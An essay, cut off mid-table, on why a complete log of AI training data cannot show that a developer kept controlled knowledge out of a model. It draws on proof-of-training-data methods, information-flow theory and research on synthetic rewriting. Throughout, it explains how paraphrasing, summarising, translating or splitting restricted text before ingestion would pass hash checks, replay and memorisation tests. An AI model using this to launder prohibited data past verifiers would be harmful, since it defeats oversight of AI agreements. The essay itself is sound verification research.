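# Why a complete log of AI training data cannot rule out prohibited knowledge that was rewritten before it was logged

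## What a complete training-data log records

A training-data log lists the documents that a company or laboratory uses to train an AI model. Researchers who study international rules for AI have proposed such logs as evidence, since an outsider who can only question a finished model learns little about what went into it. A log might support a ban on controlled knowledge, which is information that an agreement or law bars from a model's training, however it is worded. The developer trains the model and keeps the log, and the verifier is the outside party that checks whether the developer obeyed the ban.

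A log lists documents, but the rule concerns the knowledge in them, which may come from a restricted text that isn't in the log. Someone may summarise that text, translate it, or have another model write new pages from it, and the developer may then log only the result. Laundering means passing controlled knowledge through such routine operations so that the logged documents no longer show where it came from.

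### From raw text to training run

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the Russian company Yandex, describes how the company assembled its training data. The main training run covered 17.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yandex's crawler collects web pages, and a parser reduces each page to plain formatted text. Classifiers, which are smaller models that score documents, then remove the low-quality ones. Yandex adds books, scientific papers, news, source code and text that software extracted from scanned pages. It also removes duplicates and filters the data against the tests later used to evaluate the model.

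Material is lost at each stage of building a training corpus. Yandex staff gathered web pages that helped to answer factual test questions, then searched for them in their own corpus. They found that 41% of the pages had never entered the raw collection, filters had removed another 24%, and 35% remained in the final corpus.

Ingestion is the moment a document enters the recorded training pipeline, and the developer chooses when that happens. A developer could start recording when the crawler fetches a page, or only when a cleaned and rewritten text reaches the training store. Either log could be complete from the point where recording starts.

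Security agencies already treat this stage as a risk. *AI Data Security*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA released with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners, covers data risks from development to operation. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the agencies want detailed records of how an organisation obtained, processed and modified its data, along with signed ledgers that allow additions but no deletions. Another firm, Alston & Bird (2025), singles out ingestion as a point where an attacker could intercept, alter or replace data. This advice is meant to stop intruders, but under an agreement the developer may be the one hiding something, and a check at ingestion does not cover what the developer did to the text before then.

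### What the custody log holds

A custody log is a tamper-evident record of every document from ingestion to its use in training. For each document, it holds a cryptographic hash, the source, the time of ingestion and the batches in which the model trained on it.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches a given hash. The developer can therefore hand over the hashes immediately and the documents later, and the verifier can confirm that these are the documents that were hashed.

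Hashes also protect the log itself. The system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) arranges log entries in a Merkle tree: it hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes together, and repeats this until one string, the root, remains. A developer who publishes the root cannot afterwards alter an entry without producing a different root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) extends the idea to the training run, with one root for the list of document identifiers and a chain of hashes for the training steps, each link depending on all the earlier ones. An auditor makes four checks:

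- recompute the root from the document identifiers;
- replay the chain from the first entry to the last;
- confirm that the recorded starting and final weights (the numbers that make up the model) match the real ones;
- look for contradictions among the recorded results.

The source field is less standardised. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a minimum record for each component of a corpus: its origin, collection method, licence, filtering and deduplication policies, and resulting dataset versions. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds sampling policies, code versions and run times, all of which the developer signs and ties to the finished model. Both work mainly at the level of whole datasets, so a custody log with an entry for every document would be much more detailed.

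The batch field is harder to fill in than it sounds. A model learns in steps, and each step uses one batch of text. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe software that cuts documents into tokens during the run and packs them into sequences of fixed length. For the last phase of training, they drew pieces at random from a buffer of thousands of open documents, so one long document could appear in many batches. They also trained on only 17 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens they had prepared. The log must therefore record both whether a text entered the corpus and whether it was used in training.

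### Why an agreement would rely on such a log

Published documentation is a poor substitute for a complete log. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Thirty-seven releases met the criterion for corpus size, but only three met the criterion for a breakdown by subject. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports, of which 29 give a token count and two describe the data mixture fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. The reviewers agreed poorly on that last item, so the count of two may be off. A verifier who reads only public reports will usually know how much text a model was trained on but very little about what that text was.

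*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed account of where a log would fit. In its scheme, the developer first confidentially declares its models, data and code, and the verifier then tests the declaration. Testing declared work has two subgoals.

Subgoal 1.A is to verify that the declared training happened as claimed. Subgoal 1.B is to check whether the declared models, data and code, assuming they were reported accurately, have the properties the rule requires. Two further subgoals cover undeclared work on known or hidden computing clusters. A cheater will target the subgoal where detection is least likely, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

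A custody log bears directly on 1.A. For 1.B, it supplies the material that the verifier must examine. Baker and colleagues describe a developer who honestly declares data containing prohibited biological sequences and so breaks the rule despite an accurate declaration. The same can happen with laundered text, but the violation is harder to spot because the text no longer looks prohibited. One remedy Baker and colleagues list for suspect data is tracing a sample of it back to a legitimate origin.

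These methods are also limited to monitoring very large computations, on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. A rule about 90% of a leading model's training data falls within their scope. A ban on controlled knowledge may not, because it applies to all of the data and a small amount of computing could break it.

### What a proof of training data establishes

A developer could fabricate a log after training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this problem with a "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that a particular set of data produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over the data, the training settings and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier then has three main tools.

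The first tool ties the run to the data in advance. The developer must compute a random seed *s* from the whole dataset:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, ∘ joins strings end to end, and s_rand is a random number the developer chooses. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document would completely change the order, so a developer cannot train first and then search for a more innocent-looking dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

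In the next step, replay, the verifier takes a checkpoint, trains it on the data the developer declared for the following segment, and measures how far the result is from the next declared checkpoint. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the test allows a small difference. Replay takes a lot of compute, so a verifier can run it on only a few segments.

The third tool needs little enough computation to run on every segment. It relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this as the model's average error on text held out of training, minus its error on the document. This difference should jump at the checkpoint where the document appears in the log. When the verifier samples 1% of the data, the seed and memorisation tests together add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run.

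The experiments were small by current standards. The main ones used a model with 124 million parameters and about 8.8 billion tokens. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to a single segment. The memorisation test missed it because a verifier cannot test for documents that nobody has declared. The change in the weights showed a suspicious spike, and replay exposed the discrepancy. The researchers concede, however, that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and they present the method as a set of heuristics without a mathematical guarantee.

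Later work has tried to firm up the guarantee:

- Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, produce cryptographic proofs that fine-tuning, a shorter later stage of training, used a committed dataset.
- *ReplayAudit* (2026) combines sealed records of fine-tuning with selective replay.
- *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims at negative evidence as well, meaning proof that a developer did not use a given piece of data.

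Much of this is not yet ready for use between rival states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. Replay also requires a data centre that both sides trust.

Even if all these checks worked perfectly, the verifier could conclude only that these documents, in this order, produced these weights. The checks would not show what the documents mean or where their content came from, because each d in the formula is just a string of characters. If a developer trains on a paraphrase of a restricted text and declares the paraphrase, the seed check, the replay and the memorisation test will all pass, because the declaration is true. The developer could also pass a test showing that it never trained on the restricted text itself.

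### How much training text is already rewritten

A permitted transformation is an operation on text that is lawful and routine in itself, such as paraphrase, summary, translation, splitting or synthetic generation (having a model write new text). Developers now apply these operations at the scale of trillions of tokens, so a verifier cannot treat rewritten text as a warning sign.

Sirovatka and colleagues report more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion of these come from web documents that a model rephrased, for example by turning a page into questions and answers or rewriting it in the tone of a textbook. They do not state what share of the final mixture this text makes up.

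NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a corpus of 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and synthetic web text together make up about 49% of the first training phase and 38% of the second, but the paper gives no separate figure for the synthetic text. NVIDIA also added 5.4 million machine-written summaries of court cases, as well as quiz questions that a model wrote from facts in Wikipedia articles. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company produced about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating English originals, and used only a small part of it in its own training. *It's All Training* (2026) presents an open corpus of entirely synthetic text for all of a model's training.

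Yandex says it rewrites text to present the same knowledge in varied forms while keeping the facts intact. Its example recasts two sentences about the founding of Saint Petersburg in 1703 as a riverboat guide's patter, as an old chronicle and as a question with its answer. In a small experiment, a model trained on repeated copies of encyclopedia pages scored 59.5% on a test of facts, and adding rewrites and question-answer pairs raised the score by 6.9 points. Developers rewrite text because the information survives the rewriting, and laundering depends on the same property.

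Another organization may also do the rewriting before the developer obtains the data. The corpus table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes a set of synthetic question-answer pairs that NVIDIA had published earlier, which makes up 4.3% of the training tokens. An accurate log entry for one of those pairs could list only NVIDIA's dataset as the source. Someone may have recorded the page the pair was based on, as NVIDIA does for its translations, but the developer's log would be complete without that record.

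### An invented report and five documents

Suppose an agreement restricts a report on the imaginary harbour town of Tolbury, and the controlled knowledge is one harmless fact from it, that the town's tower clock runs four minutes fast. The developer never ingests the report, but the custody log contains the following five documents, among billions of others.

| Document | Operation before ingestion | What it contains |
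|---|---|---|
| 1. Travel article | Paraphrase | When the bell in Tolbury strikes noon, the real time is 11:56. |
| 2. Digest of local curiosities | Summary | "Tolbury: public clock, +4 min." |
| 3. German web page | Translation | "Die Turmuhr von Tolbury geht vier Minuten vor." |
| 4. Ferry record | Splitting | The last ferry on 3 May cast off at 22:00 by the radio time signal. |
| 5. Short story | Splitting and synthetic generation | As the last ferry casts off on 3 May, a passenger looks up at the Tolbury clock and reads 22:04. |

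The first three documents each state the fact or make it immediately obvious. The ferry record and the short story, which a language model wrote, reveal it only when read together. None of the five documents quotes the report.

Every entry in the log is accurate. The hashes match the files, the sources are the websites and datasets the developer took them from, and replay confirms the batches. A search for the report's hash or its key sentence finds nothing. At a thousand tokens each, the five documents would make up about three ten-billionths of a corpus the size of Yandex's, or three ten-millionths if each were copied a thousand times.

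A log can be complete and true even if the model has trained on the controlled fact. Much of the text in such a log existed in other forms before ingestion. How confident, then, can the verifier be that no controlled knowledge reached the model?

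## Why tracking documents does not track the information in them

The verifier cannot use the hashes in the log to rule out restricted information. A hash identifies one string of characters, but many strings can carry the same information. "The tower clock in Tolbury runs four minutes fast" and its German translation state the same fact and have unrelated hashes. They are semantic duplicates, meaning texts with the same content but few or none of the same word sequences. Checking a log for restricted documents therefore does not establish whether it contains a restricted fact. Information theory can state this distinction exactly.

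### A short code in a long report

Let K be a restricted fact, D a document, and T any operation on the document, such as a summary or a translation. The mutual information I(K;D) is the number of bits by which reading D reduces a reader's uncertainty about K, on average. One bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The data processing inequality then states:

I(K; T(D)) ≤ I(K; D)

The inequality means that no operation on a document can add information about K that the document did not already contain. It does not require any of that information to be lost, and if an operation keeps all of it, the two sides are equal.

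Suppose a 2,000-word report on an old museum contains the eight-digit code for the lock on its bicycle shed. If all 100 million possible codes are equally likely beforehand, the report gives a reader log₂(10⁸), or about 26.6, bits of information about the code. Someone then condenses the report to one sentence: "The code for the old museum's bicycle shed is 40718263." The table compares this summary with other versions of the report, assuming that nothing else in the text hints at the code.

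| Version | Share of the original's length | Information about the code |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 100% | 26.6 bits |
| Report with the code blacked out | 99.95% | 0 bits |
| One-sentence summary with the code | 0.5% | 26.6 bits |
| One-sentence summary with only the first four digits | 0.5% | 13.3 bits |
| Full German translation | about 100%, in different words | 26.6 bits |

The summary drops nearly all of the text but keeps the whole code. A search for copied passages would flag the blacked-out report, which still has most of the text, even though it is the only harmless version in the table because the code has been removed. Such a search measures how much text two documents share, which can be high when they share no information about K and close to zero when they share all of it.

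### Where the inequality gives less protection than it seems to

The inequality holds only if T has no access to K except through D. A translator who already knows the museum's code could write it back into the blacked-out report, and the translation would then contain 26.6 bits that its source did not. Language models that rewrite text often contain information missing from the source, because their developers trained them on much of the public web. Even if a log entry correctly names a harmless source page, the rewritten page could therefore contain prohibited knowledge.

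Mutual information also ignores how hard it is to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, even if the reader cannot decipher them. Decrypting them makes them useful but does not increase the mutual information.

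Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a measure for learners with limited computing power. Among all programs P that finish within a set time, they look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to reproduce the data X with the program's help. They call the length of the best program the "epiplexity" of the data, and it stands for the structure that such a learner can extract. Processing can increase this quantity. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games alone, without any human data.

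So a model may learn more about K from a rewrite than from its source, even if the rewrite contains no more information about K. This is consistent with Yandex's experiment with encyclopedia pages, in which the model learned facts from rewrites and question-answer pairs that it had not learned from repeated copies of the pages. A verifier who traces a logged text back to its source and finds the source harmless still has to examine the logged text.

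### Why custody works for goods and fails for information

Custody records suit physical goods. If someone takes a kilogram of metal from a store, a guard can detect the loss by weighing what remains. This kind of accounting fails for information because people can copy it without any loss to the original, it has no unique physical form, and others can derive it independently.

Information can be copied without changing the original or leaving a trace. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote. Wrong results would give the customer evidence of a problem, but if the program passes the data to the program's owner, there will generally be "no indication" that anything happened. Similarly, an employee with lawful access to a restricted report can summarise it from memory while the report stays on its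 shelf and its custody record remains correct.

Lampson's list of possible leaks also shows that information depends little on its carrier. A program can leak data by writing it to a file or sending it in a message, but it can also encode the data in the bill it issues for its services, in the times at which it locks a shared file, or in how heavily it loads the computer. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut that leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and tens of bits would still be enough to hold the museum's code.

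Independent derivation is the hardest of the three for a custody system to handle, because it requires no leak. The National Security Archive (2025), a publisher of declassified US government records, has documented the best-known demonstration, the Nth Country Experiment. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a country with no access to secret information could design a nuclear weapon. It gave the task to two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

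The participants could use published, unclassified literature and unclassified computing and technical help from the laboratory, but they had to avoid all contact with classified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's expression in a meeting might have revealed that their approach was right. They still held security clearances, since US law treated any weapon design they produced as secret as soon as they created it.

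Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The project concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. A State Department notice described the result as a workable design by three young physicists working part-time.

A complete log of what these physicists read would have listed no secret documents, yet they arrived at restricted knowledge. Their isolation may also have been imperfect. The laboratory's report discusses possible security leaks, both at Livermore and in the open literature, but government reviewers blacked out the details. If the laboratory could not be sure where three closely supervised people got their ideas, a verifier will find it much harder to be sure where the information in billions of web pages came from.

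The most thorough way to remove knowledge from an AI model is to delete the problematic documents and train a new model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that this directly targets only information observable in the deleted documents. The new model may still hold the unwanted information in latent form because of what it learned from the remaining documents.

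### How computer security tracks information

This is a long-standing problem in computer security. Access control, the usual way to protect a file, determines who may open it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, note that access control restricts the release of information "but not its propagation". Once a program has lawfully read the file, the access rules do not govern what it does with the contents. A custody log has the same gap, except that the rewriting happens before the log records anything. The log shows which documents arrived, but does not track what information went into them.

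Lampson's confinement problem is how to run an untrusted program so that it cannot leak its customer's input. He requires the program to be memoryless, so that it keeps nothing from one use to the next, and any program it calls to be trusted or confined in the same way. The customer must also determine everything the program puts into legitimate outputs such as the bill, and into side effects such as its load on the machine. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel for leaks in a system of even moderate complexity.

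These conditions are useful for assessing a generator, a model whose outputs serve as training text for another model. A generator isn't memoryless in the relevant sense, because its weights hold what it learned in training. Giving it only approved pages to rewrite controls one of its two inputs, but not the other, which is everything its own developer trained it on.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the method that most later work builds on. Every item of data gets a label, and every result takes the combined label of everything that went into it. If a program computes a value from inputs with labels a₁ to aₙ and stores it in a place with label b, the operation is secure only if

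a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ → b

Here ⊕ combines labels and the arrow means "may flow into". Denning's example is a system with medical, financial and criminal records. A figure computed from someone's medical and financial records carries both labels, and a program may store it only where both are allowed. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a unique smallest label that covers both. A chain of permitted steps therefore cannot launder information into a place it could not lawfully reach in one step, a protection that a list of hashes lacks.

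Denning also showed why this is hard to enforce. Suppose b starts at 1, and a program sets it to 0 if a secret number a is 0. Anyone who later sees that b is still 1 knows that a is not 0, even though the program never changed b. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Similarly, if someone building a corpus uses a restricted report to decide which public pages to include, the selection carries information from the report even though none of the pages does.

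Such systems aim for noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, says roughly that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later receives. An observer can test this by comparing the public output of two runs that differ only in their secret input. If the output is the same, the secret has not leaked.

Applied to training data, the test would compare the actual corpus with the one that would have existed if nobody had written the restricted report. A log describes only the actual corpus. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why that is not enough. It calls the record of one execution a trace. An auditor can check some rules against a single trace, such as a rule that a program never writes to the network after reading a file. Noninterference cannot be checked this way, because whether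 one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system could produce.

A custody log is a trace of a single training run. A verifier can use it to determine whether the developer trained on a document with a given hash but, by Clarkson and Schneider's reasoning, not whether the restricted report influenced the logged text. That would require a comparison with what the text would have been without the report. Replay doesn't provide this comparison because it only repeats the same run. Producing it would mean rebuilding the corpus, and every generator that contributed to it, without the report.

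Even a perfect result on this test would not rule out independent derivation. Livermore's physicists could have produced the same design if every secret file in the country had been blank. An agreement could, in principle, rely on noninterference if it forbade a model only to learn from certain sources, but no record of origins is enough to show compliance with a ban on the knowledge itself.

### Label creep

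If a verifier applied Denning's rule to training data, each logged document would inherit the labels of every source it was derived from, and restrictive labels would spread. When a program mixes a secret value with public ones, the result becomes secret, and so does whatever the program computes from that result. Denning describes some early systems in which a label could only become stricter. Sabelfeld and Myers call this effect label creep and conclude that it made labelling data while a program runs too restrictive to be generally useful.

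*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) found that label creep rose steadily during the run of most of the programs it examined. A method that ignores implicit flows produced 45.4% less creep than a stricter one, but it misses any information that travels through those flows.

Language models make the problem worse, because any word of the input may affect any word of the output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) covers agents, which are language models that read messages and operate software tools. Its basic rule gives each response the labels of everything in the model's input, which the paper calls sound but possibly "overly conservative". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state "label explosion", where every piece of data carries the label "everything" and the labels no longer serve their purpose. One remedy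 it suggests is a graded label that estimates how much information an output carries about each input.

Methods that try to work out which inputs really mattered have made progress:

- *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the label creep in an agent built on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, while missing real flows in 3.9% of episodes.
- *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested a tracker that judges flows by meaning on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow. It missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, a system that tracks labels, missed 92 and raised 106.

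In the second experiment, the meaning-based tracker raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios that contained no information flow but involved several sources or overlapping topics. This should worry a verifier because a training corpus has the same conditions, with thousands of unrelated pages covering the same subject.

The agents in these experiments also had a short list of messages as input, so the researchers could check which messages influenced a given action. Training data does not offer this advantage, because a generator's input includes its entire training corpus. Suppose that a corpus the size of Yandex's contains one restricted page of a thousand tokens, which is one part in 17.5 billion. Under the cautious rule, everything the generator writes inherits that page's label, including a reworded cake recipe. A model trained on the recipe inherits the label too. If that model's output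 ends up on the web, the next crawl passes the label on to corpora whose developers never used a generator.

Most capable generators learned from a large part of the web, so nearly all of them would carry the label for nearly any subject that had ever had a restricted page online. The verifier would have to reject all of the more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens that Sirovatka and colleagues reported for the Trinity models, along with most other recent corpora, and few parties would sign an agreement that required this.

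The alternative is to drop the label wherever the restricted page probably had no effect. Someone would then have to judge what the generator drew on for each text. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives a reason to doubt such judgments, because nobody can cleanly locate a single training example within a model's weights. Dropping labels this way would make the system usable, but the verifier would not know how much restricted information remained in the unlabeled texts.

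### What a log can still do

A defender of custody logs could accept all of this and still want one, partly as a deterrent. A developer who wants to train on restricted documents must then declare them, falsify the log and risk exposure by replay, or do the extra work of laundering them, whereas without a log the developer could use them directly in secret. Laundering takes people, who may disclose it, and it leaves the rewritten documents in a log that nobody can alter afterwards, so a verifier with better tools could search it again years later.

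That last point seems the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on what the verifier can detect today. Otherwise, deterrence depends on the chance of being caught, and a log alone adds little to that chance if the text was rewritten well enough to hide its source. A log mostly deters the crudest violations and pushes a determined developer towards the ones that are hardest to detect.

A log also narrows the verifier's search from anything a model might have read to a finite set of documents. Some evidence from language models restricted to old texts suggests that controlling documents limits knowledge in practice. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens from the years 1700 to 1913. They measured the probability that various models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Models restricted to old texts assigned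 lower probabilities to events after their cutoff dates, while an ordinary modern model showed little change across the centuries.

The same research shows how knowledge can enter a model despite a rule about which documents it is trained on. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. According to Luo and colleagues, the model correctly identified the US president of 1936. They treat this as leakage, though the model could conceivably have guessed, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

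Old books pick up modern library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes. Luo and colleagues filtered these out but still consider complete removal difficult. They also avoided having a modern model write the answers for the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They think the choice of words in such answers would still carry traces of the present after explicit modern facts were deleted. A verifier has to plan for a developer who, unlike these researchers, may want to include later knowledge.

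Logs do help establish responsibility, but only in a limited way. If an investigator later proves that the digest of Tolbury curiosities came from the restricted report, the developer cannot deny having trained on the digest. But the log would not show who wrote the digest or whether the developer knew where its contents came from. A developer who bought the dataset innocently could have the same log entries as one who carefully disguised the report's contents.

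The remaining objection is that the code example is unusual, because eight digits are useful on their own and few dangerous abilities are like that. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the Nth Country report, cited a common post-war belief in an atomic secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but argued that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer. Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same as the three in the experiment, Frank suggested not, because those three ranked in the top quarter of US physicists with doctorates. If a serious ability takes thousands of documents to teach, laundering becomes a large operation, and the verifier has thousands of chances to notice something.

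This objection is reasonable, and how much protection it implies depends on how much text a model needs to acquire an ability, which has to be measured. But the experiment is also evidence against it, because the physicists succeeded thanks to open literature that already held most of what they needed. A model that has learned from most published science starts from a similar position. What matters is how much more it would need to learn to gain the restricted ability, and for some abilities that may be little.

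Lampson suggested that customers who could not close every channel tolerate some leakage but limit its capacity. A verifier can similarly ask how much controlled knowledge could have passed into a logged corpus unnoticed. A low limit would meaningfully protect a body of know-how that fills a library. The limit would have to be below 27 bits to protect a fact the size of the museum's code.

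## Judging rewritten, summarised and translated text

The amount of controlled knowledge that could enter a logged corpus unnoticed depends on how much of it survives rewriting. Researchers can measure how much survives by rewriting a set of documents, training a model on the rewrites alone, and then giving it a closed-book test, in which it answers questions about the originals without access to either version.

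### Paraphrase and expansion

In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues set out to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 first lists the people, places and ideas in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three items from the list, and writes a new text about how they relate. Repeating this for pairs and triples of items produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the source.

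The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on this text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals. Its accuracy without access to the originals rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The same model without the extra training scored 60.4% when software looked up the relevant passages for it. Training on the rewrites therefore improved accuracy by about 80% as much as looking up the passages did.

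Training on the originals gave a worse result than no extra training. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on a small, unusual set of texts may have damaged the model's general command of English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms. They also tried simply paraphrasing the articles repeatedly, but accuracy rose more slowly than with EntiGraph, and they stopped at 38 million tokens. GPT-4 could answer 51.3% of the questions without the books, so some of EntiGraph's gain may come from facts that GPT-4 added from memory.

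Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares rewriting with repetition more closely. The team trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways, always with ten exposures to each document, and then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes through the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
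|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite of each document | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites of each document | 1 | 28.94% |

Training on the rewrites gave better results than training on the originals, but by about five points at most, and the team gives no margin of error. Moonshot went on to rewrite other large collections, each at most twice. It also compares each rewrite with its source to check that the meaning matches. This is useful to a verifier because a developer must have both texts to run such a check and could keep them for inspection.

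A model may already have learned some of the contents of an encyclopedia or a published book. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, avoided this problem by inventing facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on each fact, either as one statement repeated in two formats or as 24 examples that included rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Lenient grading accepted any answer that stated the fact, while strict grading required the right conclusion from it.

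With repeated statements, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points above the strict one, so the model could often recite a fact it couldn't use. Varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. More repetition did not consistently improve the model's use of the facts. However, 24 differently worded prompts that asked only for the fact reduced the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, so the model did not need worked applications to learn to apply a fact.

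Varied text also slowed forgetting. The team taught the model twenty facts in a row and then asked about the earlier ones. It answered 1% correctly when every fact had been taught as a repeated statement, and 46% when every fact had been taught through varied examples. In a further experiment, teaching the later facts with varied examples raised retention of an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while the way the team had taught the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. Real corpora mix subjects instead of presenting one fact at a time, but they contain plenty of varied text, so a verifier should not count on later training to erase a laundered fact.

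A model still learns little from a single paraphrase. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, calls learning from small specialised collections after the main training "highly data-inefficient". According to the EntiGraph paper, a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied texts to learn each fact. Twenty-four were enough for Qwen3-4B, but that model was trained on one fact at a time. A verifier should therefore worry less about one reworded page than about many pages that restate the same content. Such semantic duplicates are hard to find.

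### Why rewriting can teach more than the original

Rewriting can make a fact easier to learn without adding any information about it. A model learns by predicting the next word, and it tends to learn a connection only in the form and direction in which the text states it. For example, a model trained on "A is B" has trouble learning that B is A, which researchers call the reversal curse. A varied set of rewrites will usually include some sentences that state the fact as "B is A".

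Rewriting also brings together facts that the source keeps apart. Yang and colleagues describe this with a simple mathematical model, in which a document is a set of links between names and a language model memorises only the links it reads. Suppose a village history states that Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carla, Carla is older than Dev, and Dev is older than Eva. A reader can work out that Ana is older than Eva, but a model that only memorises has just the four stated links. A generator with the whole history in its input can write out all ten. As it produces more text, the share of all possible links that the trained model knows is roughly

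Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k) · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here t is the amount of synthetic text, p is the share of links that the source states, and C is the further share that a reader could deduce from them. Some deductions turn up sooner than others, so the formula sorts them into groups. μ(k) is the proportion of deductions in group k, and aₖ is the chance that one more text supplies a given deduction in that group. The curve rises, slows and levels off at p + C, and it closely fits the accuracy the researchers measured up to 455 million tokens.

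Faithful rewriting cannot take a model beyond that level, but it can state conclusions that the source left its readers to work out. A reviewer who compares a rewrite with a restricted report sentence by sentence may find no match for the rewrite's most important sentence, because the report never states that conclusion.

### Stored facts that a model fails to retrieve

A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small models the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Their main model completed that sentence correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the right answer when the request was a list item, "- Capital of X:".

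The model had still learned the capitals. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the successful sentence produced, accuracy on the list form rose from 0% to 96.3%. They also trained a second copy on the same plain statements, after it had practised five ways of asking about other countries. It scored 97.7% on the list form without any intervention. A copy that had practised on currencies instead of capitals scored 90%.

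This probably limits laundering only slightly, even though a model could learn a fact from a paraphrase and then be unable to use it. Jang and colleagues taught each fact in one fixed sentence, whereas laundered text could come in many wordings. Their main model also had only 410 million parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost four times as large, answered 60.3% of the list requests without special practice. Commercial developers also train their models on many questions and answers about unrelated subjects, and this kind of practice made the capitals retrievable.

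The finding matters more to anyone who tests a finished model, because the model may have learned a fact even if it answers questions about it wrongly. O'Neill and colleagues found further evidence of this in 54 cases where their model failed every question about an earlier fact that it had learned from repeated statements. The model typically still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had before learning the fact. In the median case, 69% of the original increase remained.

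### What a summary keeps and what it drops

A summary usually keeps the main result and deliberately leaves out the procedure, the supporting numbers and the exceptions. Suppose a clockmaker's report identifies which of eight equally likely faults makes a tower clock run fast. It then describes the repair in twelve steps, which must be done in a particular order, each with one of 16 settings. A one-sentence summary of the report names only the fault.

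| Content | Full report | One-sentence summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which fault | 3.0 bits | 3.0 bits |
| Order of the twelve steps | 28.8 bits | 0 bits |
| The twelve settings | 48.0 bits | 0 bits |
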